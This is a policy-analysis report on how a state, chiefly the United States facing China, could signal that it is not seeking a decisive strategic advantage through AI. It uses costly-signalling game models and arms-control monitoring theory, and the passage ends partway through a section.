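# How a State Could Show It Is Not Seeking a Decisive Strategic Advantage Through AI

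## What rivals fear, and what a signal of restraint has to do

Some researchers and officials expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could impose its will on every other state and keep doing so. A government that suspects a rival of attempting this has reasons to race, to sabotage the rival's work, or even to start a war before the rival finishes. A government that is not attempting it therefore has good reason to offer reassurance, which means trying to convince other states that its goals are no threat. This is difficult because a country that wants cheaper drug discovery would buy many of the same chips as one that wants to rule its neighbours.

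As of December 2026, the two states that matter most are the United States and China. In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the US military is among their customers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, warns that foreign governments may think these companies are closer to the state than they are. It cites research finding that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. China's aims are hard to judge from outside. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the think tank CNAS, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) is becoming a higher priority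 for Beijing but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Rivals fear that a state will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, points out that a technology that would have been enough for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since a dominant state may also have to be safe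 from attack, both now and later.

Writers on strategy have since applied the term to states. Patell and Guest define a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a DSA, with which a state would almost certainly get its way, from an "overwhelming" advantage, with which it would get its way with almost no harm to itself. A state with a DSA could still leave its rival alone, because in a fight it would lose trade or put some of its cities at risk.

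Official American language comes close to the term "decisive strategic advantage" without using it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump promised, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Most of the memorandum deals with procurement, testing and staffing, and a lead in AI falls well short of the power to dictate outcomes to the world. Still, "decisive" and "enduring" match the two parts of the definition, and an analyst in Beijing reporting on American aims can now cite both words from an official document. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), from August, is milder. It justifies leadership in AI as a hedge against surprise and accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some areas. Its examples are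 biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space, and do not include AI.

A state that wants to calm its rivals could claim that it is not seeking a DSA, that it could not get one, or that it would not use one. Each claim needs quite different evidence. Whether anyone could get a DSA is mostly a question about technology, on which a rival will trust its own scientists. A promise not to use one faces what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, which is that a state's good behaviour while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of what it will do once it is much stronger. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say or do before gaining a DSA that would bind it afterwards, when ordinary international pressure would no longer work. The first claim, which is the subject of this report, has the advantage of being about present conduct (what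 a state builds, trains, funds and forbids), and rivals can respond to what they find while they still have the means.

### Why the fear matters even if it is mistaken

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and all end up worse off although none wanted a fight. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense version of this in AI. Analysts cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and their tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same balance of power and draw opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

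*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption behind racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, any rival that understands it should regard the project as a threat to its survival and consider attacking before the project succeeds. The racing state avoids this danger only if its rivals don't recognize the threat, if it can keep an enormous project secret, or if its rivals think they can win the race themselves, in which case its own victory is far from certain.

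Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody race and races only because it expects the other to, so good evidence of the other's restraint can stop the race. Such evidence would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that states put survival above supremacy. A state that wanted supremacy for its own sake would exploit a rival's restraint.

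The gravest response to the fear is preventive action, meaning sabotaging or attacking a rival now to stop it from becoming too strong later. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They propose a system of deterrence based on the same impulse. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for dominance must expect others to disable its project. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training. If these failed, they could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to missiles, and in the extreme case to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building underground would not help much, since an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build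 and remains vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation. They also want would-be saboteurs to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that merely serves consumers, and they argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Under MAIM, a state that can prove it is not bidding for dominance makes its data centres less likely to be attacked.

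In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is dangerous and not credible. Neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. Mazarr thinks nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

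Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM works as described, in a scenario where the United States leads in AI and China tries to sabotage it. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70 percent. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The product is roughly 25 percent. The product of the first two estimates, 42 percent, is more relevant to the risk of war because it includes the cases in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they would have to be far too high for the danger to be negligible.

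Mazarr's alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium, starts from formal pledges by both countries not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make its society and its AI infrastructure robust enough that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's plan calls for transparency about American posture, but it also calls for hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would leave a nervous rival with less to look at.

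### Could AI give one state such an advantage?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it would escape nuclear deterrence altogether, for instance because new sensors revealed every submarine and mobile launcher, or because its missile defences stopped any surviving missiles. Only the monopoly amounts to a DSA. The route they fear most is automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems. An AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed could be copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become one that rivals never close. The argument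 is strongest on speed. It is much weaker on weapons, because the paper lists things that superintelligence might invent with little explanation of how any of them would work.

James Fearon, a political scientist, challenges that weak point in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To cancel the effects of nuclear weapons, AI would have to enable either a reliably disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can also add decoys or isolate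 its command systems from outside networks. Near-perfect defence looks harder still to Fearon, because a state whose missiles are blocked can smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities or send them by underwater drone.

Great wealth does not solve the problem either. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control minds, and concedes that smaller improvements in first-strike ability could set off costly and dangerous arms racing. His argument also applies to states with well-hidden nuclear forces. It offers little reassurance to a country that has neither such forces nor an ally with them, and this limit matters for most of the world.

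Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, through many incremental steps and at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will take years to validate and manufacture before they yield power. If so, no single moment would let one country impose itself on the rest. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Theft could also narrow a lead, since a rival that can steal the leader's models will not stay far behind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states.

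Fearon's objection seems the strongest of these because, even granting superintelligence, he finds no way to overcome the submarines. Mazarr's is a forecast about the pace of progress, which automated research could prove wrong. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation are arguably visible now in the use of AI coding agents to build AI. Katzke and Futerman allow that gradual progress could also add up to dominance if nobody else kept pace, though they think rivals would be unlikely to stand by. A full DSA over a well-armed nuclear power therefore looks improbable, but lesser advantages that would still frighten a rival look much more likely.

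### How much reassurance is enough

None of this settles what governments will do, since they will act on what they believe. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND argues that the real pace and effects of AGI matter less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers expect of them. Even if a disarming first strike were impossible, a war could still start because a leader thought the other side was about to acquire the means for one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports a similar effect in an exercise on a US-China race. How much importance participants gave to a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI at the expense of stability in a crisis. This is suggestive at best, because people in an exercise don't face the consequences of their choices.

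A rival's beliefs can also favour peace. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that a DSA is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Each doubt reduces the reassurance needed to prevent an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival assigns probability *p* to a DSA being possible, *q* to the leading state being on its way to one if so, and *r* to that state then using it against the rival. The rival's estimate of the danger is *pqr*, and it attacks if this exceeds 10 percent. If it sets *p* and *r* at 1, it will hold back only if the evidence brings *q* down to 0.1, which requires near proof that the leading state is not on its way to a DSA. If it sets both at 0.5, *q* need only fall to 0.4, which modest evidence might achieve.

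The leading state can easily squander this margin. Mueller advises it not to oversell the military promise of AGI while a rival feels insecure, but admits that the US government has less influence over this message than companies that need to excite investors. The government itself does not always try to calm rivals. Rendall and colleagues, for example, quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A technical breakthrough could also raise *p* within weeks, and signals that had satisfied a rival when it was doubtful would then be too weak to calm its fears.

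### Three tests for a signal

Mueller's rule of thumb for such efforts is that foreign governments will go by a state's actions when they conflict with its words. But some actions are very weak evidence of a state's intentions, and three tests help to identify them.

First, rivals have to be able to observe the restraint. A government that secretly limits its largest AI projects gets no credit for doing so, just as an honest grocer gets no credit for weighing fruit accurately in the back room, where customers can't see the scale.

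A costly signal in international politics is informative because a state with hostile aims would lose more by sending it than a state without them. A used-car warranty works the same way. A dealer who offers a two-year warranty expects to pay little if the car is sound and a lot if it is a wreck, so the buyer can infer something about the car from the offer. The buyer learns much less from an expensive showroom, which costs the same whether the dealer's cars are sound or not. Formal models distinguish several types of costly signal, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether it can recover any of it.

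The last test is reversal time, which is how long a state that abandoned a restraint would need to reach the position it would have held without it. Switching off a data centre is quicker to reverse than never building one, because the government can switch it back on without first finding land, power and chips. The reversal time must be long enough for rivals to notice the change, agree on what it means and respond.

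## Formal models: which signals would an aggressive state refuse to copy?

Of the three tests, cost is the one game theory helps with most. Its models contain a restrained type of state, which would not exploit a DSA, and an aggressive type, which would. A rival cannot directly observe which type it faces. A signal separates the types when the restrained state sends it and the aggressive state would rather reveal its type than copy it. When both types send the signal, they pool, and the rival learns nothing about their intentions. Pooling can still help if the signal changes what an aggressive state will later want or be able to do.

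### Four kinds of cost

The theory grew out of the study of crises, in which a state usually wants to look tough. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to back up their words. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Such a threat hurts leaders only if they back down. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. That money is spent whether or not they later back down.

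In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) notes that a state bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, and a tied-hands cost later, depending on what it does. Two other combinations are possible. An installment cost comes later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. A reducible cost comes now, but the state can recover it by doing as it said. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which repays part of its price if the state fights as it threatened to. A state that wants to reassure its rivals instead needs a cost it can recover by keeping the peace.

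| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Paying for an international laboratory that develops inspection tools for data centres |
| Installment | Later | No | Committing to pay foreign inspectors for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a state that breaks its word pays | A president's public promise to keep training runs below a stated size |
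| Reducible | Now | Yes: a state that keeps its word recovers the cost | A deposit with a neutral third party, or chips held abroad as a hostage |

Real signals usually combine more than one kind of cost. Quek puts the total cost of fitting out European airbases to store American nuclear weapons at $384 million, and the upkeep of a single such base at about $260 million a year. These upkeep installments soon become the larger part of the signal, but they are weaker than sunk costs in one respect, because a government can stop paying them. A promise to pay inspectors for ten years is only as credible as whatever prevents the next government from cancelling it, so installments may need tied hands to support them.

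Combining sunk costs with tied hands can also make a signal less honest. In models with only one or the other, states do not bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) studied mobilisation, which combines the two because it costs money regardless and also improves the chance of winning, and found that bluffing becomes possible. Something similar could happen in AI. A government that builds a huge data centre and lets foreign inspectors in has spent money and shown some openness, but it has also gained computing power that it could use to seek an advantage.

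### Building trust by degrees

Kydd asked how states could convey goodwill instead of toughness. The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a numerical version of Kydd's game. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting against a cooperator, while a hostile state gets 1 and 2 respectively. The first meeting can have lower stakes than the second.

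Both kinds of state lose the same amount when a partner cheats them, but only a hostile state gives anything up by not cheating. So at some level of first-round stakes, a benign state will risk cooperating while a hostile one will prefer to cheat immediately. Cooperating at that level proves that a state is benign, and two benign states can then cooperate when more is at stake.

This range narrows as mistrust deepens. If each state sees a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, then with the payoffs above, the first meeting has to be worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. Below that range, a hostile state will cooperate at first and save its betrayal for later, and above it, a benign state will not dare to cooperate. When the chance is only 5 percent, the range shrinks to between 10 and 11 percent. Kydd concluded that reassurance is possible however deep the mistrust.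 This is true in the game, but very mistrustful states would have to set the stakes of the first meeting very precisely. When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, volunteers cooperated less often than the theory predicts.

The lower limit is the bigger obstacle in AI. If the second meeting decides who dominates the world, diplomats cannot easily arrange a first one worth 40 percent as much, or even 10 percent. Exchanging reports on AI accidents is worth far less, so an aggressive state would gladly do it. The exchanges may still prevent accidents, but they are poor evidence of whether a state wants dominance.

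Rewarding a rival's cooperation can make that cooperation weaker evidence of its intentions. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, a modelling study, finds that a state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate too. According to the study, a less reciprocal strategy makes cooperation more informative but gives up its short-term benefits. A government that answers every disclosure about data centres with a trade concession should expect to receive more disclosures but learn less from each.

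### A game that ends in a DSA

Patell and Guest turn Fearon's game around, so that the state sending the signal wants to look restrained. The game has four steps:

1. Nature, meaning chance, draws the state's type. The state knows the result and the rival knows only the odds.
2. The state chooses a signal of size *m*.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
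4. If the rival waited, the state obtains a DSA and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive state gains *V<sub>D</sub>* by doing so, and a restrained state gains nothing. The rival loses *V<sub>B</sub>*, which is more than *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V<sub>D</sub>* and *V<sub>B</sub>* are both 100, each side would lose 10 in a war, and the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the state is aggressive. Without a signal, the rival loses 30 on average by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it attacks.

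In Patell and Guest's model, a state cannot prove its restraint by spending a large sum of money. If war would cost either state 10 and an aggressive state would gain 100 from dominance, a restrained state would spend up to 10 to reassure its rival and avoid war. An aggressive state would spend up to 110, because reassuring its rival would let it both avoid war and gain dominance. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Patell and Guest prove that this holds whatever the numbers, so sunk costs never separate the two types. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since both types have to pay them whatever they do later. Sunk costs do work in crises, because there the honest sender gains more from being believed, whereas in a race for dominance the liar gains more.

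With tied hands, by contrast, the state incurs the penalty *m* only if it exploits the DSA, so a restrained state never incurs it. An aggressive state gains *V<sub>D</sub>* − *m* by breaking its promise and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if *V<sub>D</sub>* is at most *m*. If *V<sub>D</sub>* is 100 and the penalty is 20, the aggressive state breaks its promise and is still 80 better off. The rival can work this out too, so it attacks. If the penalty were 100, the promise would hold and the rival could safely wait. Even then, both types would make the promise, so the rival would still not know which type it faced and would be relying on the penalty alone.

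A penalty as large as the gain from dominating the world is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country profited. Foreign governments would want to punish the breach, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need to care. It would still lose something, since ruling a resentful world is less attractive than growing rich among willing partners, but they don't expect this loss to be a large enough penalty.

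Reducible costs require the same condition, *V<sub>D</sub>* ≤ *m*, but do not depend on anyone's outrage. The state deposits valuable assets with a third party and forfeits them if it exploits its advantage. Patell and Guest therefore consider this one of the more promising mechanisms, though the assets would have to be worth at least as much as dominance. If the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until after that date to exploit its advantage. A deposit also exposes honest states to a risk that a promise does not. In the game, a state whose rival attacks despite the deposit loses the deposit on top of its losses from the war.

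There is one case in which the types do separate. Suppose an aggressive state also dreads leaving a DSA unused, because its rival might catch up and threaten it in turn. Write *r* for the loss it expects from this, and suppose that a restrained state has no such fear. The aggressive state then refuses to copy the promise if two conditions hold:

*V<sub>D</sub>* ≤ *m* − *c* and *c* ≤ *r*

The first condition means that breaking the promise would be no better than fighting a war now, and the second means the same for keeping it. With the numbers above, *m* must be at least 110 and *r* at least 10. An aggressive state would then rather fight at once than sign. This is demanding because the penalty must be even larger than the one that makes an ordinary promise hold. The fear of leaving a DSA unused also makes ordinary promises harder to keep. If *r* is 5, for example, an aggressive state will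 break its word unless the penalty is at least 105.

### Lowering the chance of a DSA

In this game, even the restrained state ends up with a DSA. Patell and Guest study how a state could refrain from using a DSA, and they deliberately set aside the option of not building one. This report extends their model by adding that option.

Let *p* be the chance that the state ever reaches a DSA, which combines the first two probabilities in the earlier illustration (that a DSA is possible and that the state is on its way to one). The other numbers stay the same. If the rival waits, its expected loss is 0.3 × *p* × 100, or 30*p*. If it attacks, it loses 10, so it attacks only if *p* is greater than one third. If *p* is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 15 and the rival attacks. If the state accepts limits that cut *p* to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 6 and the rival waits, even though it still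 sees a 30 percent chance that the state is aggressive. The promise with the penalty of 20 does not affect this result.

An aggressive state might well copy this signal, but that would do little harm, because a real limit on computing power restricts an aggressive state as much as a restrained one. If *p* fell to 0.1, the rival would have no reason to attack even if it were certain that the state was aggressive. The danger is that an aggressive state will only pretend to accept the limit, while building in secret or planning to lift it once its rivals relax. So for signals of this kind, the tests of observation and reversal time matter more than the test of cost.

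Observers can also easily overestimate how much a limit lowers *p*. If a state halves its new data centres while its researchers find ways to train the same models with less compute, its chance of a DSA falls by less than half. It can also be unclear whether a state lacks a DSA or has one and is not using it. Patell and Guest describe a state whose hardware verifiably prevents it from turning powerful AI into strategic capabilities, and leave open which of the two applies.

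### When leaders and aims change

This section has so far assumed that the state's type stays the same. But it could change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A new leader may take office, or the current one may find dominance more appealing as it comes within reach. No government has ever held such power, so a rival has no past cases from which to judge how this one would behave.

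In the model, a rival tolerates only a limited risk that the government will change. Even if the rival is certain that today's government is restrained, it may see a chance *s* that the government will turn aggressive before the DSA arrives. Its expected loss from waiting is then *s* × *V<sub>B</sub>*, so it attacks unless *s* is at most *c*/*V<sub>B</sub>*. If the rival would lose 10 from war (*c*) and could lose 100 by waiting (*V<sub>B</sub>*), the limit is 10 percent. If each change of leader brings a 5 percent chance of an aggressive successor who then stays aggressive, two changes keep the total just below the limit and three take it to 14 percent. A rival that fully trusted the current president could therefore still attack if the project would outlast several presidencies.

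Regular diplomacy can help a little, because each new government can repeat and explain the commitment, and a refusal would be a warning. Cutting the chance of a DSA, *p*, helps much more. If *p* is 0.2, the rival can tolerate a 50 percent chance that a trusted government will turn aggressive. A limit that takes years to reverse can also outlast the leader who accepted it, unlike a personal reputation for moderation.

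### Three barriers to reassurance

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring a rival is systematically harder than threatening one, for three reasons.

The first is the power shift problem, in which a weak state with hostile aims has every reason to behave well until others can no longer punish it. According to Yoder, this is why American observers in the early 2000s had trouble judging China. China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, but a China that secretly wanted to would have behaved in much the same way. A growing state's threats do not have this problem, because a state willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger.

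AI makes the shift in power larger and possibly much faster. Patell and Guest apply the power shift problem to penalties as well as evidence. If powerful AI multiplies a country's wealth, losing a deposit that would hurt it today may matter little by the time it has to decide whether to forfeit it. Its partners would also be losing their ability to punish it. In the game, *m* falls just as *V<sub>D</sub>* comes within reach.

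Yoder's next barrier is that reassuring signals often endanger honest states. A peaceful country that cuts its forces, passes up easy expansion or avoids the most efficient offensive weapons can leave itself exposed to its rival or to others. Arms control proves peaceful intent only if it favours the rival, since a hostile state would also sign a treaty that left it relatively stronger. Likewise, an American limit on compute would be most convincing to Beijing if China did not match it, but this would also raise China's own chance of a DSA. Honest governments will therefore tend to offer weaker signals, which aggressive governments can copy with little sacrifice.

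Yoder thinks public promises are less useful for reassurance than for threats. They seem to burden an honest state less than other signals, because it never suffers the penalty for breaking them. But while voters who value toughness will punish a leader who backs down from a threat, they may not mind one who abandons a concession to an adversary. Allies might mind, because they would wonder whether they can trust the state's promises to them, but their disapproval deters the state only if they are important to it and able to leave the alliance. They may also dislike the same adversary and welcome the broken promise.

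Markets might sometimes supply the penalty that a bare announcement lacks. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers firms under intense competitive pressure that make expensive changes as soon as they expect two governments to cooperate. If the changes are expensive enough, a leader who means to cooperate can reveal this just by announcing it. For example, if a government announced a limit on new data centres, chipmakers and power companies might cancel orders within weeks. A bluffing government would then have damaged its own industry, but only if the companies believed the announcement.

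The last barrier is doubt about which issue motivates a state's behaviour. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares a lot about shipping and military power and fairly little about the resources, so it can find the same conduct alarming or almost harmless, depending on China's motive. A state with hostile aims will claim the harmless motive.

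This doubt also applies to restraint in AI. A government may stop its largest training runs because it fears losing control of the models, because its electricity grid has no spare capacity or because investors have lost patience. None of these motives shows that it would leave its rivals alone, and the restraint might end when the problem does. The rival can count on a lower *p* while the pause lasts, but it should hardly change its view of the state's type.

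Yoder suggests ways reassurance could still work. The worried state can adopt a policy of limited containment and stick to it whatever the other side does. Hostile states then gain less by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence. The worried state can also withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves with more freedom. Such an experiment would be reckless with AI if the extra freedom let the rising state reach a DSA before anyone had interpreted the result.

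### What if both sides prefer sabotage?

Reassurance is useful only if the rival thinks the state's aims might be compatible with its own. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) instead models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both end up sabotaging each other. Evidence of good intentions would not change the outcome of such a game.

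Root then adds features of the real contest one at a time. The prospect of "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry worse, and so does the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repetition also makes it worse, which is more surprising, because repeated play often helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other's betrayals later. One possible explanation is that a state cannot count on punishing a betrayal that decides the contest. The outlook improves only in the last version, which includes existential and systemic dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on preventing proliferation.

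*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for caution about this hope. It begins with a nuclear standoff, in which a state considering a first strike has a probability π of disarming its enemy. Success is worth *V*, failure brings damage *D*, and the attempt costs *I*. The strike becomes worthwhile only when *V* reaches

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If π is one half and *I* is 10, damage of 100 requires a prize of 120 and damage of 200 requires a prize of 220, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the paper's model of an AGI race, however, *D* drops out of the calculation. Waiting does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, because the competitor goes ahead anyway. Even a far worse catastrophe would therefore not persuade a state to hold back.

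The two papers are compatible if the effect of a pause depends on who pauses. A pause by one country may do little to reduce the shared danger while the other presses on, but a pause by both could reduce it a great deal, and then *D* matters again. Shared danger is therefore a better argument for an agreement than for restraint by one side. How much this argument helps also depends on whether governments believe the danger is real. If they don't, Root's simpler games are a fair guide to what may happen.

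### How far to trust the models

Patell and Guest assume in their game that a patient rival will eventually face a DSA. They adopt this as the hardest case and think the real situation is more uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. If rivals share that view, *p* may already be below the level at which they would attack. The state then only needs to avoid raising *p*, which is easier than proving that it isn't seeking a DSA.

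The game also assumes that an attack removes the danger completely. If it removes only half, the rival loses 10 by attacking and avoids an expected loss of 15*p*. Attacking then makes sense only if *p* is greater than two thirds, so at 0.5 the rival would already have waited. The loss from a war between nuclear powers may also be far greater than 10. If it were 50, the rival would never attack, since the most it could expect to lose by waiting is 30.

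With these corrections, war looks less likely than in the basic game, provided both sides see the situation accurately. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think they may not. For example, a secret cyberattack might have crippled one side's forces without its knowledge, so that both enter a crisis expecting to win. In the game, both players know the cost of war, *c*, but a real government that badly underestimated *c* could attack a state whose restraint should have satisfied it.

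Rivals also have a third option, preventive sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect long before open war. A rival would lose much less from sabotage than from war. Suppose it loses 2 by carrying out the sabotage and removes half of the danger. Sabotage is then worth doing whenever *p* is above roughly 13 percent. The limits that cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 were enough to prevent a war in the example, but the rival would still have reason to tamper with the state's training runs. To prevent that too, the state would have to accept stricter limits or increase the rival's losses from sabotage.

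## Theories of monitoring: why restraint in AI is hard to see

A limit on computing power can reassure a rival only if the rival can check that the state is complying. Inspections are the obvious way to check, but states have seldom allowed them. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals so rarely agree to save some of that money by arming less.

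### What else inspectors learn

The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. Their own answer is that inspectors learn more than they came to find out. The argument has five steps:

1. A state that could gain by cheating will keep a deal only if it is likely enough to be caught. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
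2. If the rival's satellites and spies reach that minimum unaided, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.
3. If they fall short, the state has to open up, and inspectors may then discover other things, such as gaps in its defences.
4. If they discover enough, the rival does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum level of monitoring.
5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, there is no deal, even though both sides would have gained from one.

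For example, using invented numbers, suppose a state gains 60 if it secretly exceeds a limit on compute without being caught, and loses 40 if it is caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Its rival can reach 30 percent with satellites and spies, and needs inspections to reach 60. The deal is worth 20 to the rival, which would lose that by attacking. Suppose inspections also give the rival military information worth 5 in an attack for every ten points of detection they add. Monitoring at 60 percent then gives it information worth 15, which is less than the deal is worth, so it keeps the deal. If the information is worth 10 for every ten points instead, the rival gains 30 and prefers to attack. The state foresees this and refuses any monitoring above 50 percent, which is too little to stop it from cheating.

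In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however large the prize for cheating. A rival that saw a violation at once could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. In principle, this holds even when the prize is a DSA. But it depends on immediate detection, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished AI model gives no warning.

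Iraq shows that a state's obstruction of inspections can be misread as evidence of hidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections, especially at his palaces and at the agency that both concealed weapons work and protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to admit American inspectors to its data centres, the refusal would likewise be poor evidence that it was seeking dominance.

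AI inspections could be dangerous in similar ways. If states are prepared to sabotage each other's AI projects, they could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. They consider information about how a state uses its chips much more sensitive, because it includes trained models and algorithms that a rival could use immediately. Daley adds that even a narrow record of compliance might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival with better AI could learn more from the same records, so a government has to consider what they might reveal years later.

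Careful design can sometimes reduce the danger that inspections will expose secrets. In talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate could also keep each side's secrets from the other, but only if neither side could infiltrate it, and inspectors in Iraq were reportedly infiltrated.

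The amount of monitoring a limit requires also depends on how strict the limit is. Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference if the state already had a hundred. By the same reasoning, a compute cap that leaves both countries with large data centres should be easier to monitor than a ban, since a small hidden cluster would add little to what each already has.

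### The dead zone

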